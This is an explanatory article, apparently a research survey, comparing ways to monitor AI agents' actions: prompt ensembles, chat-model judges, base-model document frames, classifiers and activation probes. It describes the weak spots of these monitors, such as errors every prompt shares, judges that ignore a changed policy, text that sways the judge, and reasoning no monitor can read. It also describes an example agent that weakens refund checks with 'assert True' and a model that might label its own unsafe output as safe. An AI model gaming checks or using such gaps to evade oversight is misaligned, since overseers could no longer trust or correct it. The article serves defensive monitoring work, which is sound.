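When the labelled data matched the test data, one well-chosen prompt did as well as 15 and used a fifteenth of the compute. Averaging the 15 prompts' scores held up better on new data at false positive rates of 5% and 10%, but at 1%, the limit closest to a monitor's needs, the single prompt caught more on both benchmarks. Every method raised over three times as many false alarms as intended on the second benchmark, so a monitor's threshold needs to be checked on its own logs.

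Averaging ratings across prompts improved ranking in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), where chat models rated the quality of text under five wordings. On three datasets, the average rating correlated with human scores at 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single prompt. The researchers didn't test running one prompt five times, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from varying the wording.

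Researchers can also use labels to decide how to weigh the prompts. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) asked eight models to predict which posts people of a given race and gender would find offensive. A small classifier then combined the yes-or-no verdicts from four prompts. Four verdicts can form only 16 patterns, so the classifier could learn the best answer to each. It was significantly better than the plain prompt in 58 of 64 combinations of model and group and worse in none. It also beat the best majority vote in 29 combinations and lost to it in two, even though the researchers had given the vote an advantage by choosing its prompts on the test data.

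Roughly half of those posts were offensive, and each group had about 90 to 6,400 training examples. An agent's log may contain too few known unsafe actions to fit such a classifier, unless the developer plants some. Fitted weights also do little to correct errors that the judges share. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by their accuracy, the panel's accuracy on the main dataset rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

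### Disagreement as a reason to ask a person

If prompts disagree about an item, a monitor could send it to a person. Weng, Li and Martin tested this idea too. Items whose scores varied widely across prompts were harder to judge in all 14 combinations. For one model, the average prompt misjudged 46% of the items in the tenth with the most variation and 17% in the tenth with the least.

But the mean score was a better guide than disagreement for choosing which items to set aside. The researchers removed up to half of the items and measured the errors among the rest. Removing the items whose mean score was closest to 0.5 worked best in 11 combinations, and removing those with the most disagreement worked best in two. This is probably because all the prompts can produce uncertain scores for the same item. Eight scores of 0.5, for example, show no disagreement but don't indicate whether the item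 is safe.

About 40% of the items in both benchmarks were unsafe, so this result may not apply to a log where unsafe actions are rare. The deleted refund limit in the earlier example has a mean score of 0.21, so a rule that selects items with scores near 0.5 could miss it. Its one score of 0.95 would make it stand out under a rule based on disagreement. Nobody appears to have compared these rules on rare unsafe actions, or on a base model with different document frames.

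Sending every disputed item to a person could also take too much time. With rating scales, Subasic and colleagues found no majority among the five wordings for 41% of items. For yes-or-no questions, the original prompt matched the majority 95% of the time. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs the cost of a human check against the cost of an undetected error. It also looks for signs that the model lacks evidence or that the policy has a gap. This distinction is useful for agents' work because a reviewer can open another file to find missing evidence but can't fill a gap in the policy.

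Humans still need to check judgements on which all the prompts agree, because unanimous judgements can be wrong, as Kohli's results show. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines uncertainty, mismatches between judges and sensitivity to small changes into one risk score, and finds errors even where a panel largely agrees. A team that can check 50 actions a day might check the 40 with the highest average scores, the five with the widest disagreements and five chosen at random from those that every prompt considered safe. Only the random checks could reveal a kind of unsafe action that all the prompts miss.

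## How do prompted base models compare with chat models and trained detectors?

A developer can score the refund edit by prompting a base model with a document frame, asking a chat model directly, using a classifier fine-tuned on labelled edits, or applying a probe to a model's internal activations. Nobody seems to have compared all four on the same agent records, so any comparison has to rely on studies that each tested two or three of them, usually on other tasks.

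### Labels, cost and changes of policy

| Approach | Labels needed | Cost per item | How to change the policy | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framed base model | None, or a few dozen exemplars | One pass over frame, exemplars and item | Rewrite the frame and relabel the exemplars | Often close to guessing without exemplars; small changes of format matter |
| Instructed chat model | None | One pass, plus any written reasoning | Edit the instructions | Overconfident; may keep to its own standard |
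| Fine-tuned classifier | Hundreds to many thousands | One pass, often through a small model | Usually relabel and retrain | Can fail on kinds of item missing from its training data |
| Probe | Dozens to thousands | Almost nothing if it uses activations the agent has already produced | Relabel and refit | May track the wrong property; needs access to activations |

The label counts are rough because they depend on how hard the task is. Text in the item can influence any model that reads it.

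Exemplars account for most of the computation when prompting a framed base model. Thirty-two records of 300 tokens each add 9,600 tokens before a 300-token item. But the exemplars are the same for every item, so a program can process them once, then store and reuse most of that computation.

When a base model and its chat version get the same plain question, the chat version is usually more accurate but worse calibrated, as in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' exam results. The base models that beat commercial chat models in Wen and colleagues' study had been fine-tuned on labels from internal coherence maximization, so they belong in the table's third row.

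A probe is the simplest of the four. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with a model of only three neurons, whose average activations on text about cats are [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Those numbers define a direction that stands for cats. To adapt the idea to the refund case, suppose the neurons average [0.8, 0, 0.35] on unsafe edits and [0.2, 0.1, 0.35] on safe ones. The difference is [0.6, −0.1, 0]. If the refund edit produces [0.7, 0.1, 0.5], its score is

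0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.41.

The midpoint between the two averages scores about 0.30, so the probe flags the edit. Real models have thousands of such numbers at each layer, and researchers usually fit the weights by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages.

### A probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to fit probes without labels. Farquhar and colleagues later showed that their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), can track an irrelevant property instead of the truth. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, story endings and other general tasks, with about nine prompts per dataset. The table shows average accuracy. The prompted verdicts use a threshold that makes the two answers equally common, which raised their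 accuracy by about five points.

| Model | Prompted verdict | CCS | Probe fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.0% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.7% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 4 points leaves out T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Including it would shrink the gain to about 1.2 points, and most of the remaining gain comes from T5. But the accuracy of CCS varied less across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the prompted verdicts. On prompts designed to produce wrong answers, prompted accuracy fell by up to 9.5%, while CCS accuracy didn't fall.

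GPT-J is the only one of the six models that is a base model in the usual sense. Its prompted verdicts were barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on labels scored 78% using the same model's activations. Part of that gap reflects what the probe learned from the labels. The rest suggests that GPT-J's activations held information that the prompts, which were not elaborate document frames, failed to elicit.

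Another practical problem with CCS is that it sorts claims into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, but a monitor would need at least a few labelled items to choose between them. By 2025, newer methods performed much better than CCS, as internal coherence maximization did on Wen and colleagues' truthfulness task.

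### A question followed by a probe

Prompting and probing can also work together. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested what they call prompted probing on a version of GPT-4o, a chat model:

1. Put the item in the prompt, followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?"
2. Run the model up to the point where its answer would begin.
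3. Record the activations at the last token, about three quarters of the way through the layers.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those activations, using labelled items.

Their explanation is that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, where a simple classifier can use it. Without the question, that information may be spread across the passage.

The safety data were 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Tillman and Mossing trained on 80% of them, which would include roughly 600 examples of harassment if the test set is representative. They also tested on about 10,000 film reviews and 10,000 GPT-4o answers to difficult factual questions. Half of the answers were wrong.

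Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labels to do well. Asking GPT-4o for a verdict and comparing the scores of Yes and No was a strong baseline, but probes could beat it once they had enough labels. The difference was largest on the factual questions, where every kind of probe did much better than asking for a verdict. Adding the model's Yes/No score to the probe's output gave no real improvement over the better of the two alone.

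Tillman and Mossing found that putting 1 to 32 labelled examples in the prompt didn't improve GPT-4o's verdicts either. On harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the verdicts worse. The length of the prompt may be the cause, since the passages were often hundreds of tokens long. Shrivastava and colleagues' results show that base models depend much more on examples.

Prompted probes also worked fairly well on new kinds of text. When trained only on English passages, they did better on other languages than plain probes that scored similarly on English. A rival method based on a sparse autoencoder did worse on this test. The autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It needed 136 billion tokens of pre-training, but with this method the monitor doesn't need the extra pass for the question.

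The order of the prompt affects the cost when a monitor asks several questions. Suppose a log has 2,000 tokens and the monitor asks ten questions of 50 tokens each. If each question comes before the log, the model has to process

10 × (2,000 + 50) = 20,500 tokens.

If the log comes first, the model can process it once and reuse the result, for a total of

2,000 + 10 × 50 = 2,500 tokens.

Tillman and Mossing found that the order requiring less compute worked almost as well. A document frame can save compute in the same way by putting the agent's record above the review form.

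These tests probably underestimate prompting, as Tillman and Mossing acknowledge, because they put little effort into the wording and didn't let the model reason first. They also didn't test fine-tuned classifiers, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is a reason to expect a trained classifier to do better when labels are plentiful and the policy is stable.

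The closest evidence for base models on safety items comes from Canavan and colleagues' test with shell commands. One probe on the larger Llama outscored every prompted verdict when malicious sequences were rare or absent in the training data. A developer who has a base model's weights and some labels should therefore try a probe under the document frame before spending weeks on the frame's wording.

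### Does a chat model apply the policy it is given?

Chat models are attractive mainly because changing the policy only requires editing the instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether the verdicts change to match the new policy. Their 13 judges were ten general chat models and three models trained for safety checks. The main test set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the right label under a new policy.

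The original policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child abuse, and violence and hate, with exceptions for neutral information. Removing it from the prompt changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. A judge's verdicts can therefore closely match a policy that isn't in its prompt, so high accuracy on a standard benchmark doesn't show that the instructions had any effect.

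The researchers then wrote two unusual policies. The first classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The second classified any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even a request for support services. These policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average.

Most judges can apply an arbitrary rule, so a general inability to follow instructions doesn't explain this. Under a policy in which only ball sports were unsafe, most were more than 95% accurate on texts about sports and other harmless topics. The exceptions included Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, both trained for safety checks. The original requests never mention sport, so every verdict on them under this policy should have been "safe". Most judges got these right, but the Claude models and the small Tiny Aya got 15%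 to 45% wrong. Some judges have trouble applying a rule that conflicts with what they learned to call unsafe.

With the labels 1 and 2 and no mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the policy changed than they did with the original verdict words. Changed verdicts aren't always correct, so the table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items, for the same multilingual data.

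| Policy and material | Labels "unsafe" and "safe" | Labels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, requests | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe, requests | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Any mention unsafe, requests | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Any mention unsafe, requests with responses | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Neutral labels greatly improved results in the second row and made them much worse in the last. They are worth trying when a company's policy differs from common practice, but only if there are labelled items to check the results against.

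Examples had little influence on these judges. On the multilingual requests, two to four correctly labelled examples raised the average F1 score from 0.68 to 0.71, and the score was 0.69 with the labels swapped. On another benchmark, swapped labels lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.57, mostly because of a few weaker judges. New facts were more useful. On 194 requests that depended on recent slang or events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. A note on what an obscure internal library does could help a monitor in the same way.

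Weng and colleagues seem to reach a more positive conclusion, since their judges changed many verdicts on agents' actions when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. Much of the difference may come from the choice of items. Human labels differ between the two policies for only about 10% of the benchmark's records, but the researchers chose their main sample so that such records made up half of it. If the policy test kept that share, about half the verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek's model would then have changed too many (71%) and Claude Haiku too few (32%).

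GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge added later, changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy's strictness changed, all from unsafe to safe. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning had no more effect on it than running the same prompt again. So at least one recent chat model responds to a policy's strictness without being swayed by its phrasing. Adding irrelevant version numbers and review committee notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts in the four smaller judges, mostly towards "unsafe". Ticket numbers and similar details can make a base model's document frame more convincing, but this result is a reason to keep them identical for every item.

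Base models might follow an unusual policy more faithfully than chat models. Alloula and colleagues suggest that judges may acquire their fixed idea of safety in post-training, which base models don't go through. Google's PaLM base models also followed reversed labels better than their instruction-tuned versions did. But a base model isn't trained to obey a written policy, so the exemplars would have to convey most of the new rule. Nobody has run Alloula and colleagues' test on base models.

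### How far base models escape post-training

Base models are also not fully independent of chat models. *Base LLMs refuse too* gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion), and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

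Chatbot text in the pre-training data is one likely cause of the base models' refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. Their internal workings also resembled those of the chat models. A direction in each chat model's activations controls refusal, and adding it to the corresponding base model's activations made refusals much more common. Removing the refusal direction from the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models almost eliminated their refusals. Post-training had apparently strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

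Developers sometimes add such text on purpose. Readers of the post pointed out that Qwen2's pre-training data included text written by Qwen 1.5 models and examples of instructions and answers. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's data, which may also make refusals more likely by removing examples of people complying with harmful requests.

LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its web data ends before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. One of the researchers later tested Pythia 12B, another base model trained on older text. It refused 13% of the requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming not to understand.

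Another reader suggested that a base model would predict far fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". This fits the idea that the document determines whose reply the model predicts. All these prompts cast the model as an assistant, and people wrote about assistants who decline improper requests long before chatbots existed. Framing the document as a review by a named engineer should make a base model less likely to predict a chatbot's behaviour, although it can't remove what the model learned from chatbot text.

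Refusals are only a rough guide to whether a base model will make a good monitor, because a monitor that compares the probabilities of " Yes" and " No" gets a score even if the model was most likely to write "I cannot". The greater risk is that the base model has learned to judge code as chatbots do. A developer can check for this by running the base model and its chat version on the same labelled records and correlating their errors. If the errors nearly coincide, the base model adds little as a second opinion. An older base model would be less influenced by chatbots, but LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the request, and a monitor that weak would be no use on a long agent log.

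### Which base models people can use

Most of the open-weight base models in the recent experiments come from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Researchers at AI companies can also test base models that their companies haven't released. For example, Anthropic's staff have tested the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but customers can use only the chat model.

In practice, most developers are choosing between an open base model and a considerably stronger commercial chat model, not between the same model before and after post-training. The base model's better calibration has to make up for weaker knowledge and reasoning, which is hard when the item is a subtle change to a large program. The base model is more competitive when the judgement is simple, when the team needs token probabilities that a commercial service withholds, or when the logs are too sensitive to send to another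 company.

Anthropic is moving towards monitors that use a model's internals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that reading models' outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

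Using the agent's own model as its monitor is risky because, as Tillman and Mossing point out, training might lead a model to label its own unsafe output as safe, and a monitoring question could trigger this behaviour. A plain probe avoids the trigger because it doesn't involve a question. A separate base model also avoids it, as long as it doesn't share the agent's weights, but it has access only to the text. That is enough to catch the refund edit, because `assert True` appears in the record. But if an agent plans to weaken the refund checks next week and hasn't written the plan down, the framed document will contain no evidence of the plan for the base model to judge.
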